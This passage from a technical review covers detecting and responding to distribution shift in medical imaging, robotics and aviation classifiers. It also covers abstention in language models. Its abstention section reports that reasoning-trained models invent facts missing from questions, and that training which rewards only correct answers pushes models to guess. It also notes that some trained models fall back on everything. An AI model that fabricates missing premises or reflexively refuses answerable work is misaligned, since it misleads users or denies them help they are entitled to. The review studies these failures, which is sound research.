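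The 2024 version of the paper misstates this condition. It defines prevalence shift as a change in $P(Y)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed, whereas the standard definition, which Lipton and colleagues use, fixes $P(X\mid Y)$. If $P(Y\mid X)$ is fixed, class proportions can change only if the distribution of images changes, which is covariate shift, so the error would erase the distinction that the method depends on. In a real outbreak $P(Y\mid X)$ does change, since the same cough or ambiguous shadow is more likely to mean pneumonia. When a reviewer questioned the definition, Roschewitz and colleagues replied that it was a typo, and the 2025 conference version has the standard one. The procedure was always consistent with the standard definition.

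### Which test detects which shift

Roschewitz and colleagues used real medical images and created shifts by changing which ones they sampled. The task for two chest X-ray datasets, PadChest and RSNA Pneumonia, was to detect pneumonia. For EMBED, a dataset of mammograms from six scanners, it was to sort images into four classes of breast density. For diabetic eye disease, the team merged three public collections of retinal photographs from India, France and the United States, ranging from high-quality scans to phone pictures. The reference sets had 1,000 or 2,000 images, except for mammograms, where they had 1,000 exams of four images each. The new batches had 100 to 1,000 images, or 50 to 250 mammogram exams, and the team repeated each test 200 times.

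The two tests had nearly opposite weaknesses. The next table shows the share of shifts Roschewitz and colleagues detected on PadChest with 1,000 images.

| Test | Pneumonia from 4% to 20% | Women from 51% to 25% | One scanner from 42% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Features (MMD) | 65% | 100% | 100% |

Running both tests together detected close to 100 percent of shifts on average. With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected only 25 percent of scanner shifts, while MMD detected at least 80 percent with every trained feature encoder tested. MMD did worse with an encoder that had random weights.

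The choice of encoder mattered most for subtle shifts. A network can learn to detect pneumonia without representing a patient's sex, just as Li and colleagues' network could be trained on cats and vehicles without learning what separates cats from dogs. Self-supervised encoders learn from images without labels and keep more general information. Tests using them detected 85 percent of gender shifts on average with 250 X-rays and all of them with 1,000. A self-supervised encoder trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs sometimes did better than one trained on medical images, so a hospital may not need to train its own.

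These results seem to conflict with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that the output test was best overall. The likely reason is that rotating a digit or adding heavy noise changes a digit classifier's predictions, while a change in the share of women barely affects a pneumonia model's outputs. The output test's failure to detect the gender shift is also less worrying than it looks, because a shift that barely changes the outputs may not need a response. However, accuracy can still fall for some patients without changing the overall distribution of outputs.

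Tests can even detect differences that have no practical importance. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, partly because people had written the sixes at slightly different angles. The classifier still labeled them accurately.

### How often the procedure names the right kind

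In the table, a case counts as correct only if the procedure detected the shift and identified its type. The figures are averages over the shift strengths that Roschewitz and colleagues tested.

| Actual shift | Images in the batch | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence only | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or site only | 500 (1,000 for mammograms) | 89% |
| Prevalence and gender, RSNA | 1,000 | 97% |
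| Prevalence and gender, PadChest | 1,000 | 75% |
| Prevalence and scanner, PadChest | 1,000 | 77% |
| Prevalence and scanner, mammograms | 1,000 | 79% |
| Prevalence and site, retinal photographs | 1,000 | 100% |

The conference version, which tested a somewhat different set of shifts, reports averages of 91 percent for prevalence shifts and 87 percent for covariate shifts with 500 images. The average was 75 percent for prevalence and gender shifts together.

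These accuracies are much higher than the 62 percent DISC reached in naming the kind of shift for single ImageNet images, but the procedure chooses among only three kinds and uses hundreds of images for each decision. The perfect result on retinal photographs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three collections differ in country, camera and image quality at once. The 77 percent for PadChest, where images from both scanners belong to one dataset, is probably closer to what a hospital would see after replacing a machine.

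Step 4 classifies a shift as one of prevalence alone when it finds no remaining difference. This biases it toward that result in small batches, which may contain too few films to reveal a difference. If pneumonia rises sharply in the same week that a slightly different scanner arrives, the procedure may detect the rise in pneumonia and miss the change of scanner.

### What the wrong correction does

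Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner and prevalence stays at 5 percent, but the model now wrongly marks 11.1 percent of films without pneumonia, up from 3 percent. It marks about 14.55 percent of all films, the same share as in the January outbreak. Engineers who look only at that share will estimate a prevalence of 15 percent and correct the outputs for it.

The correction multiplies the odds of pneumonia on every film by about 3.4. If the hospital treats a probability above 50 percent as positive, every film that the model originally rated above 23 percent will now count as positive. The scanner had already caused too many false alarms, and the correction adds more. The same correction would be right in a real outbreak. In simulations, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) obtained nearly perfect calibration this way, even when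 the new proportions were estimates. Aligning January's outputs with last season's during an outbreak would be just as serious a mistake, because it would leave more than half of the pneumonia patients unmarked.

The procedure of Roschewitz and colleagues offers some protection, because the new scanner's films should still have different features after the resampling. But step 5 could give the wrong result. The resampled reference set contains 15 percent pneumonia, so the model marks about 14.55 percent of it too. If the rest of the output distribution also happens to match, the difference in outputs disappears and the procedure reports a shift in prevalence as well, which would lead the hospital to correct for an outbreak that isn't happening.

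No one knows how often such mistakes harm a model in practice. Another reviewer of the conference paper objected that it tested no correction methods, so it had not shown that knowing the kind of shift is useful. Roschewitz and colleagues answered that many corrections suit only one kind of shift and that the wrong one can make a model substantially worse. The arithmetic above supports their answer, but their experiments measure only how often the method names the shift correctly.

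### One result with several causes

When the procedure reports a covariate shift, it has shown only that changed proportions of the known classes don't explain the new batch. The labelling rule may still have changed, and Dolin, Li and colleagues note in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) that it is usually impossible in practice to verify that it hasn't. The same result can therefore have several causes.

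| Cause | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | A new scanner | Harmonise the images or adapt the model |
| Population | Older patients | Possibly none, if the training data covered such patients |
| Manifestation | A known disease affects the body differently | No correction without strong assumptions |
| Unseen class | A new disease | Send films to a radiologist and collect labels |

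The first three rows follow Castro and colleagues, who separate a patient's anatomy from the image of it. A new scanner changes only the image, while a different population or a changed disease alters the anatomy. The test compares images, so it can't identify which kind of change occurred. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't distinguish a new scanner from a new population, and suggest adding records such as patients' age and sex.

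The unseen disease is a more serious gap because the procedure has no category for it. No mix of the known classes reproduces films of a new disease, so if there are enough of these films to detect, the procedure will report a covariate shift, with or without a prevalence shift, and engineers may start looking for a scanner fault. If the hospital changes its definition of pneumonia but the films stay the same, the procedure will report no shift.

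Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data differ and reweight the training examples to match, a standard remedy for covariate shift, but performance hardly improves. The hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements. Butler and colleagues add that $P(Y\mid X)$ can also change for several reasons, each of which needs its own remedy: the disease process may have changed, a hidden common cause may have become more frequent, or the hospital may be selecting patients differently.

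They also argue that several components of the data usually change together in healthcare. COVID-19, for example, had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. In March 2020, the data for a chest X-ray model could therefore have included a new disease and a rise in recorded pneumonia at the same time.

Astronomers face the same ambiguity. *Search for dark matter subhalos among unassociated Fermi-LAT sources* (2025) trains classifiers on gamma-ray sources of known type and applies them to unidentified ones. The two groups differ in a parameter that describes a source's spectrum. This difference could mean either that the unidentified group contains a different mix of Galactic and extragalactic sources, or that sources of the same type differ between the groups.

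Castro and colleagues recommend choosing between such explanations by reconstructing how people collected and labelled the data. An equipment log that records a new scanner on the day the shift began is strong evidence about the cause of the shift, which no calculation on the films can replace.

### Batches in daily use

A hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a day can fill a batch of 500 in half a day, but a clinic that takes 20 a day needs 25 days. Until the batch is full, the clinic has to treat each patient without knowing whether anything has changed. CALD also works on batches, so it involves the same delay. Roschewitz and colleagues propose testing a rolling window of recent images. Just after a scanner change, most images in the window still come from the old scanner, so the shift is as hard to detect as the shifts in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments that altered only a tenth of a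 batch.

*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents a free Python library that compares batches of data from different months or hospitals. The library measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) and plots the batches as points, with similar batches close together. A sudden jump, a slow drift and a seasonal cycle look different on the plot, and a table links each pattern to possible treatments, such as retraining on data collected after a jump or recalibrating by season. The library needs labels to show how the inputs change within each class or how much performance drops.

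Fernández-Narro and colleagues applied it to notes from 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain between 2014 and 2025. The plots showed an abrupt change at the end of 2014, which the team attributes to new protocols and a new system for storing information. There was also a smaller change in March 2020, but the team has not yet found its source.

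## Trials of systems that act on the signal

Most of the experiments so far ended with a score, a label or an alarm, and left people to decide how to treat the input. Other researchers have built systems that choose the treatment automatically, and measured results such as how long a model kept making too many errors or whether a drone reached a safe landing place. All of these systems use more information than just an OOD score.

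### A controller for changing data

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) present Drift2Act in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*. The system monitors a stream of inputs and chooses among seven actions. They estimated the gain from each action by trying it on simulated shifts. A gain of 1 means that the error rate 150 steps later is 10 percentage points lower than if the system had done nothing.

| Action | Cost | Gain, covariate shift | Gain, concept shift |
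|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recalibrate | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Adapt the model to recent unlabelled inputs | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Request labels | 0.05 each | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Abstain | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Roll back to an earlier, validated model | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Retrain | 12.0 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

To use these gains, the controller must estimate the kind of shift. It computes five signals: the MMD between recent and reference features, how well a classifier can distinguish them, the change in the model's average uncertainty, the change in its calibration, and the largest feature shift in any subgroup. The calibration signal needs labels, so it can respond to concept shift even when the inputs stay the same. A small model trained on simulated shifts turns the signals into probabilities for four states: no shift, covariate shift, concept shift, and a shift confined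 to a subgroup. The controller weights the gains by these probabilities. If only covariate and concept shift are possible, adapting has a higher expected gain than requesting labels whenever covariate shift is more likely.

A second mechanism measures harm directly. The controller draws a random sample from a window of 1,024 recent inputs and requests their labels, which arrive 50 steps late. If the model is wrong on a share $\hat R$ of $n$ labelled inputs, the upper bound on its error rate in the window is

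$$U=\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{\pi^2n^2}{6\delta}}$$

$\delta$ is the probability of a wrong bound that the method allows at that step, and these probabilities add up to 5 percent over the whole stream. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, provided the sampling is random. When $U$ is at most 0.20, the controller may choose any of the first four actions in the table. Above 0.20, it must abstain and schedule either a rollback or, if it has rolled back too recently, retraining.

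Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on tissue images from a series of hospitals (Camelyon17), on photographs, sketches and clip art of objects (DomainNet), and on CIFAR images with simulated shifts. They counted a violation at every step where the error rate on answered inputs exceeded 20 percent. The table shows the results on the tissue images.

| Method | Violations | Steps to first alarm | Steps to recovery | Total cost |
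|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 22 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Abstain when confidence is low | 14 | 24 | 160 | 9.8 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 35 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Adapt at every step | 3 | 18 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Drift2Act without the risk bound | 7 | 19 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 20 | 62 | 24.6 |

The alarm-only system detected the shift almost as early as Drift2Act did, but took more than three times as long to recover. Adding the risk bound reduced violations from 7 to 0 here, from 11 to 1 on DomainNet and from 8 to 0 on the CIFAR stream. The labels used for the bound therefore seem to provide information about harm that the other signals lack. They are less useful when they arrive late. With a delay of 100 steps, recovery took 78 steps and there was one violation.

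### Replacing the kinds with one score

Lamaakal and colleagues also removed parts of the controller one at a time. One version replaced the probabilities for the kinds of shift with thresholds on a single drift score, which comes close to directly testing whether one number is enough.

| Version | Tissue: violations | Tissue: steps to recovery | DomainNet: violations | DomainNet: steps to recovery |
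|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 0 | 62 | 1 | 88 |
| Single drift score | 4 | 90 | 6 | 128 |
| MMD as the only signal | 3 | 83 | 5 | 121 |
| Labels requested at a fixed rate | 2 | 76 | 3 | 106 |
| No forced abstention above the limit | 6 | 88 | 9 | 142 |

With the single score, the system recovered more slowly and used nearly the same total resources. Lamaakal and colleagues say this is because it could no longer match its actions to the kind of shift. That is plausible, but the shifts in both streams were mainly changes in appearance, so the system had few kinds to distinguish. Part of the benefit may come from combining several signals over time, which would help even if every shift were of the same kind.

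Some of the paper's numbers also conflict with its description of the method. The controller requests at most 64 labels at a time, and with 64 labels the formula adds a margin of at least 0.30. $U$ would then exceed 0.20 even if the model made no mistakes, so the controller would always abstain. It would need at least 173 labels, with no model errors, to continue normally. Yet the paper reports that the controller intervened in only 10 percent of the steps at which the tissue model was already safe. The experiments must have pooled labels across steps or used a different bound. The paper also sets the cost of adapting at one unit per step, but reports a total of 58 for adapting at every step, when recovery alone took 74 steps. The comparisons are therefore better evidence of which parts help than of how much they help.

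The bound also lags behind the current error rate because it is based on an average over past steps. If a model's error rate jumps from 5 to 40 percent, the average over the window takes about 490 steps to reach 20 percent, including the label delay. The margin makes the bound cross the limit sooner, but a hospital that wanted a fast response would need a shorter window, and would therefore have to label a larger share of its films.

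### Robots with several fallbacks

A classifier can withhold an answer, but a moving robot always has to do something. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should therefore design the monitor, the planner and the fallbacks together. Failing to detect an unfamiliar bird far away may not affect a delivery drone, but failing to detect a nearby tree may make it crash. A fallback can also create a new danger, for example if the drone lands on a busy road.

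Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built such a system, called AESOP. Its fast detector converts a description of the scene into a vector $e$, and compares it with stored vectors $e_i$ from normal operation. In the simplest version, the score is

$$s(e)=-\max_i\frac{e_i^{\top}e}{\|e_i\|\,\|e\|}$$

A high score means that the store contains nothing similar to the observation. The threshold lets 95 percent of normal observations pass. At ten observations a second, the other 5 percent would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average, and a drone that landed at every alarm would rarely complete a delivery.

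After an alarm, a large language model receives the scene description, the task and a list of fallbacks. It returns either "continue" or one of the fallbacks. Because this takes time, the planner maintains paths to each available fallback region that all share their first $K$ steps. The drone follows the shared steps, usually slowing down, so every option is still open when the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone then reaches the chosen region within a fixed time if the answer takes no more than $K$ steps and the drone moves as the planner's equations predict.

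The second stage, a language model, was tested on written scenes for an air taxi, some with harmless anomalies and some with dangerous ones. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89 percent of the dangerous scenes and 10 percent of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 did so in 82 and 28 percent, and a small Llama 2 model performed close to chance. The fast detector had already flagged scenes of both kinds. To separate them, the system needed knowledge of the world, such as that an aircraft on a known flight path is less worrying than a fighter jet.

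In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP reached the chosen fallback region every time. An earlier planner that did not account for the language model's delay succeeded in 23 percent of flights, and one that planned a recovery only after detecting a danger succeeded in 15 percent. This is strong evidence for the planning method, but the measure counts a flight as a success even if the language model chose the wrong region. The test on written scenes covered only the decision to fall back, not the choice of region. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of fallback needs further analysis.

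A real drone then had to land on a red box among scattered objects. When another drone occupied the box, it diverted to a blue one, and when both were occupied, it went to a holding zone. A keyboard on the ground, which was not in the stored observations, set off the detector, but the language model correctly let the landing continue. These flights used GPT-3.5, which took 3.1 seconds on average to answer. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds, long enough for a drone flying at the simulated speed of 2.5 metres a second to travel 47 metres. Both models are now several generations old, so these times may be out of date, but a system still needs to leave time for the second judgement.

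The choice of features also affects how many inputs reach the second stage. In simulated driving scenes, a detector based on image features falsely flagged 5 percent of normal scenes. When the stored images came only from routes that never passed a hazard, the rate rose to 57 percent, because any unfamiliar street looked anomalous. Classifiers showed the same sensitivity to appearance in the ImageNet-OOD experiments. The detector based on descriptions of the objects did not have this problem.

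AESOP's engineers had to specify each fallback region in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents a method that starts from general descriptions, such as "empty flat roofs", and is designed to find matching places and plan a safe route to one. The paper also points out that the dangers along the route may be unrelated to whatever set off the alarm. For example, if a drone diverts because its landing pad is on fire, even a perfect description of the fire doesn't reveal a crane near the alternative roof.

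Other recent work improves how failures are detected or explained. Sentinel, a monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether a robot's planned actions are consistent over time, while a vision-language model that knows the task checks video for progress. Together they detected over 97 percent of unknown failures in simulated and real handling tasks, but this figure doesn't measure the choice of a response. *Fail-RAG* (2026) uses a language model to suggest why a robot failed, on the grounds that the cause can be critical for choosing a correction.

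### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Separate monitors can also identify the reason for an alarm. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three problems, using the example of a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the intended operating conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within them, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that is well represented in the data.

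*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors, each built for a different problem, on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first uses other sensors to check that the aircraft's position and angles are within the planned approach. The second flags images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. The third flags values inside the network that fall outside ranges fitted to its correct detections.

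The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, and the network was wrong on 20 percent of the images. The percentages below are calculated from the results that Dario and colleagues report.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% | 38% |
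| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

On this test set, the image-property monitor was hardly better than rejecting images at random, and the operating-conditions monitor did only slightly better. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, because together they caught nearly as many errors as the sum of what each caught alone. But the three together rejected 41 percent of all images, and random rejection at that rate would have caught 41 percent of the errors. The network was still wrong on 18 percent of the images they accepted.

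The image-property monitor rejected corrupted images much more often, but many of those rejections were mistakes. Under light noise, it rejected almost every image, although the network was right on 68 percent of them. Under medium frosted blur, it caught only 16 percent of the network's errors. The monitor of internal values missed most errors under every type of corruption. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

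Their experiment scored images one at a time and did not simulate a landing. An aircraft takes many images on each approach, so rejecting one may do no harm if the next is usable, but rejecting many in a row may force the pilot to abandon the landing. The experiment also rejected the image whichever monitor raised the alarm. In a complete system, an aircraft off its planned approach might need to change course, while one with a faulty camera might need another source of position data. Hodge and colleagues say that when developers deploy a model, they should specify both the immediate response to a monitor's alert and the later repair.

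### Thresholds for an unknown hazard

Each of these systems also needs a threshold, and a threshold that suits one hazard may not suit another. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 24 monitors, one for each combination of three image datasets, two networks and four scores. Each monitor was meant to reject its network's errors and keep the correct answers. It was tested on nine hazards: three sets of new classes, three changes in appearance and three adversarial attacks.

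They chose thresholds using four collections of images: ordinary images alone, ordinary images with examples of the hazard to come, ordinary images with examples of the other eight hazards, and all of these together. One of their two criteria for a good threshold was

$$G=\sqrt{(\text{share of errors rejected})\times(\text{share of correct answers accepted})}$$

A threshold that rejects everything gets a $G$ of zero, but the other criterion, the F1 score, led to rejecting every test image in 116 of 864 early runs. Dang and colleagues had to rebalance the data before using the F1 score.

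Thresholds worked best when they were chosen with examples of the hazard the system would later face. Examples of the other eight hazards gave no overall benefit, and adding the right hazard to those eight made no significant difference. Dang and colleagues suggest that a mixture of hazards spreads the scores too widely, because it includes odd-looking images that the network classifies correctly and almost invisible attacks that it gets wrong. They advise engineers who don't know which hazard to expect to use ordinary images alone and maximise $G$. The common practice of accepting 95 percent of correct answers on ordinary images gave a worse balance between catching errors and keeping correct answers.

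Any monitor meant to catch unexpected inputs has this problem. For example, a hospital choosing a threshold has no films of a disease it hasn't seen, so its monitor will probably do worse on that disease than on the hazards used to test it.

### Hazards on the designers' list

None of these trials took place in routine service. Lamaakal and colleagues replayed datasets, the air-taxi scenes were written descriptions, and the runway images were synthetic. Prepared hazards, like the constructed shifts in the detector experiments, can show which part of a system helps, but they provide little evidence of how often a deployed system will meet a hazard its designers left out. AESOP's 500 simulated flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 percent, but this limit applies only to flights with anomalies drawn from the same prepared scenes. Sinha and colleagues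 noted in 2022 that robot tests were often limited to simple changes, such as replacing cups with bowls or day with night.

A new disease is one such omission in Drift2Act, whose kinds of shift don't include unseen classes. Suppose a hospital's model is wrong on 5 percent of ordinary films and on every film of the new disease. If a tenth of the films show the disease, the overall error rate is 14.5 percent, which is below the 20 percent limit. With enough labels, the controller could therefore certify the model as safe even though it misreads every patient with the disease. If a fifth of the films show the disease, the error rate is 24 percent. Once the window contained enough of these films, the bound would very probably exceed the limit and the controller would abstain, which is right for these patients. But it would also schedule a rollback to an earlier model, which has no label for the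 disease either.

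## Abstention in language models

A hospital can find out which scanners and diseases appear in its X-ray classifier's training data, but people who deploy a large language model usually can't check its training text, because it is vast and often unpublished. Arora, Huang and He could call business reviews unfamiliar because they had trained their own classifier on film reviews, whereas a chatbot has probably been trained on plenty of both.

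Free-text answers add a second difficulty. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *Rainproof*, point out that good detectors for classifiers compare an input with each class separately, but a text generator has no such classes. It chooses among tokens (words or parts of words), which are about a hundred times as numerous as a typical classifier's labels. They also tried to detect German sentences given to BLOOMZ, a multilingual model not specifically trained on German. Scores that needed no reference texts had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.59, and the best score of any kind reached 0.71.

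The unfamiliar part can also be the prompt, the response or both. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) studied a reward model, a network that scores how well a response suits a prompt. Translating the prompts from English lowered its accuracy at picking the better of two responses from 72.3 to 70.3 percent, while translating the responses lowered it to 65.7 percent. Slightly garbled responses made the model overconfident, but on heavily garbled ones its confidence matched its accuracy better than on ordinary text.

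### Unfamiliar text that a model translates well

Darrin and colleagues tested whether using detectors to filter out unfamiliar texts raises the average quality of a model's translations. The unfamiliar texts were either on a different subject (news, law or medicine) or in a related language, such as Catalan for a model that translates Spanish. The researchers measured quality by BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, and set each detector's threshold to pass about 80 percent of familiar texts.

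| Filter | BLEU of accepted texts, new subject | BLEU of accepted texts, related language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 18.3 |
| Softmax | 33.4 | 20.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 43.1 | 20.6 |
| Rainproof, no reference texts | 46.2 | 33.6 |
| Rainproof, with reference texts | 37.4 | 24.7 |

Familiar texts scored 46.9 in the experiments on subjects and 60.5 in the experiments on languages. The models therefore translated unfamiliar subjects almost as well as familiar ones, so discarding texts on unfamiliar subjects mostly removed good translations. The softmax filter discarded the better translations. The Mahalanobis filter discarded 63 percent of the texts on new subjects without improving the average quality of the remaining translations.

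Rainproof's first version scores a text by how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. Its second version compares those probabilities with the ones for stored familiar texts. The two versions detected new subjects almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86, but the first raised the quality of the accepted texts by 3 points and the second lowered it by 6.

### Reasons not to answer

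A familiar question can also lack a good direct answer. The first six reasons below follow the scenarios in *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 test.

| Reason | Example | Proper response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | At 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, how much should I give my dog? | Ask for the dog's weight |
| Unclear intent | Who is the president of this country? | Ask which country |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Point out that leopards have no wings |
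| Outdated knowledge | Who won last week's election? | Look it up |
| Unknowable answer | What was the first word anyone ever spoke? | Explain that nobody knows |
| Subjective question | Is modern art better than classical art? | Set out the main views |
| Too hard for the model | A competition problem it cannot solve | Admit it, or pass the problem to a stronger model |

These reasons call for different treatments, and unfamiliarity is a poor sign of any one of the reasons. The question about the dog's dose uses common words and needs only a multiplication, but it omits the dog's weight, which medical knowledge cannot supply.

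### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 17 of the 82 datasets they reviewed, plus three they made by deleting necessary context from mathematics and science questions. It has over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to test whether a model abstains too often. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another language model decided whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human judgements 88 percent of the time.

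The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical dataset with missing details. Increasing a Llama model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

Training models to reason made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, so architecture and earlier training were the same. Abstention recall fell by 24 percent on average, and it fell even in mathematics, where the reasoning models gave more correct answers. The reasoning models often invented facts that were missing from the question. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

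The likely cause is the reward rather than reasoning itself. If training rewards only correct answers, a guess can never do worse than "I don't know". Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, instead gave a reward of 1 for success, $c$ for a fallback and 0 for an error. A model then does best by answering when its chance of success exceeds $c$, as in Chow's rule. But standard training methods often ended with a model that always fell back, because the training signal vanishes once success becomes very rare. They therefore maximised

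$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error. The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so there is always pressure to keep solving problems. On AIME, a mathematics competition, their most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1 to 8.9 percent and lowered success by 3.1 points. It must have declined at least 73 percent of the time, always with the same "I don't know".

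AbstentionBench would accept that response to almost any unanswerable question. Its definition of abstention covers caveats, clarifying questions and plain refusals, so a model that said "I don't know" about the dog's dose would score as well as one that asked for the dog's weight. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), the source of the leopard question, also instructs its grading model to accept either a refusal or a correction of the premise. These tests measure whether a model abstains, but not whether it chooses the right alternative to answering.

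### Newer models

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, ran three more recent models on one AbstentionBench dataset per scenario. The table gives recall in percent.

| Scenario | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 100 | 96 | 83 |
| Unclear intent | 100 | 84 | 96 |
| Subjective | 86 | 93 | 100 |
| Missing context | 62 | 68 | 62 |
| False premise | 56 | 59 | 67 |
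| Outdated knowledge | 73 | 36 | 20 |

The percentages are consistent with samples of only 14 to 56 unanswerable questions per scenario, so small differences between models mean little. The low values for outdated knowledge may also be misleading. The original benchmark counts a question as unanswerable if its answer changed after the tested models' training data ended. If Pan and colleagues kept the old labels, a newer model that had learned the new answer would be marked wrong for giving it. Missing context and false premises remained hard for all three models. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) also found missing context to be the hardest category, with accuracy between 17 and 42 percent.

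*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark, tests models that act through software tools. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, that should make the agent stop or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

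The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 percent and GPT-5.5 passed 52.5 percent. Pass rates depended heavily on the reason for stopping. Agents passed 67 percent of pairs when they lacked a necessary tool, but only 28 percent when pieces of evidence conflicted. When the problem emerged during the task, a tool had already returned the relevant information in 74 percent of failures.

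Newer models can do well on a narrower task. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about satellite images, including 12 for which the evidence is insufficient. Ten models each correctly abstained in at least 30 of 36 attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 5.

### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

A model that gives several different answers to a question may lack knowledge, or the question may have several meanings. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate these cases by rewriting the question:

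1. A language model generates clarifications, such as "this country refers to the US".
2. The model under test answers each clarified question several times.
3. Answers with the same meaning count as one.
4. The method compares the variation between clarifications with the variation within each.

Let $X$ be the question, $C$ a clarification and $Y$ the answer. Entropy $H$ measures how widely the answers spread, and splits into two parts:

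$$H(Y\mid X)=\underbrace{I(Y;C\mid X)}_{\text{ambiguity}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{C}\,H(Y\mid X,C)}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}}$$

The first part is large if the answer depends on the clarification, and the second is large if the model stays unsure after clarification. The made-up cases below assume that wherever there is uncertainty, it is between two equally likely answers or meanings.

| Question | Total | Ambiguity | Remaining | Proper response |
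|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the president of this country? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | Ask |
| A clear question about an obscure date | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Search |
| A clear question nobody can answer | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Abstain |
| A question whose answer changed after training | 0 | 0 | 0 | Search |

Total uncertainty is the same for the first three questions, so a single uncertainty score can't separate them. The decomposition identifies the one that needs a clarifying question, but it can't separate the question about an obscure date from the one with an unknowable answer. It also misses outdated knowledge, because the model gives the same old answer every time.

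Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions are ambiguous. The ambiguity term detected those questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with about 0.55 for total uncertainty. If the scores for clear and ambiguous questions follow bell curves of equal width, 0.717 corresponds to sorting about two thirds of a balanced set correctly. AUROC rose to 0.898 when the dataset's own clarifications replaced the generated ones. The method's main weakness was therefore finding the possible meanings, which newer models may do better.

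### Choosing between asking, searching and abstaining

Detecting ambiguity is useful only if it leads to a better response. Hou and colleagues tested part of this claim by picking one intended answer to each ambiguous question and checking whether the model's answers included it. The model's answers included it more often as the number of clarifications grew, so a user who could choose among the clarified questions would more often get the right answer. The experiment didn't include searching or abstaining as alternatives.

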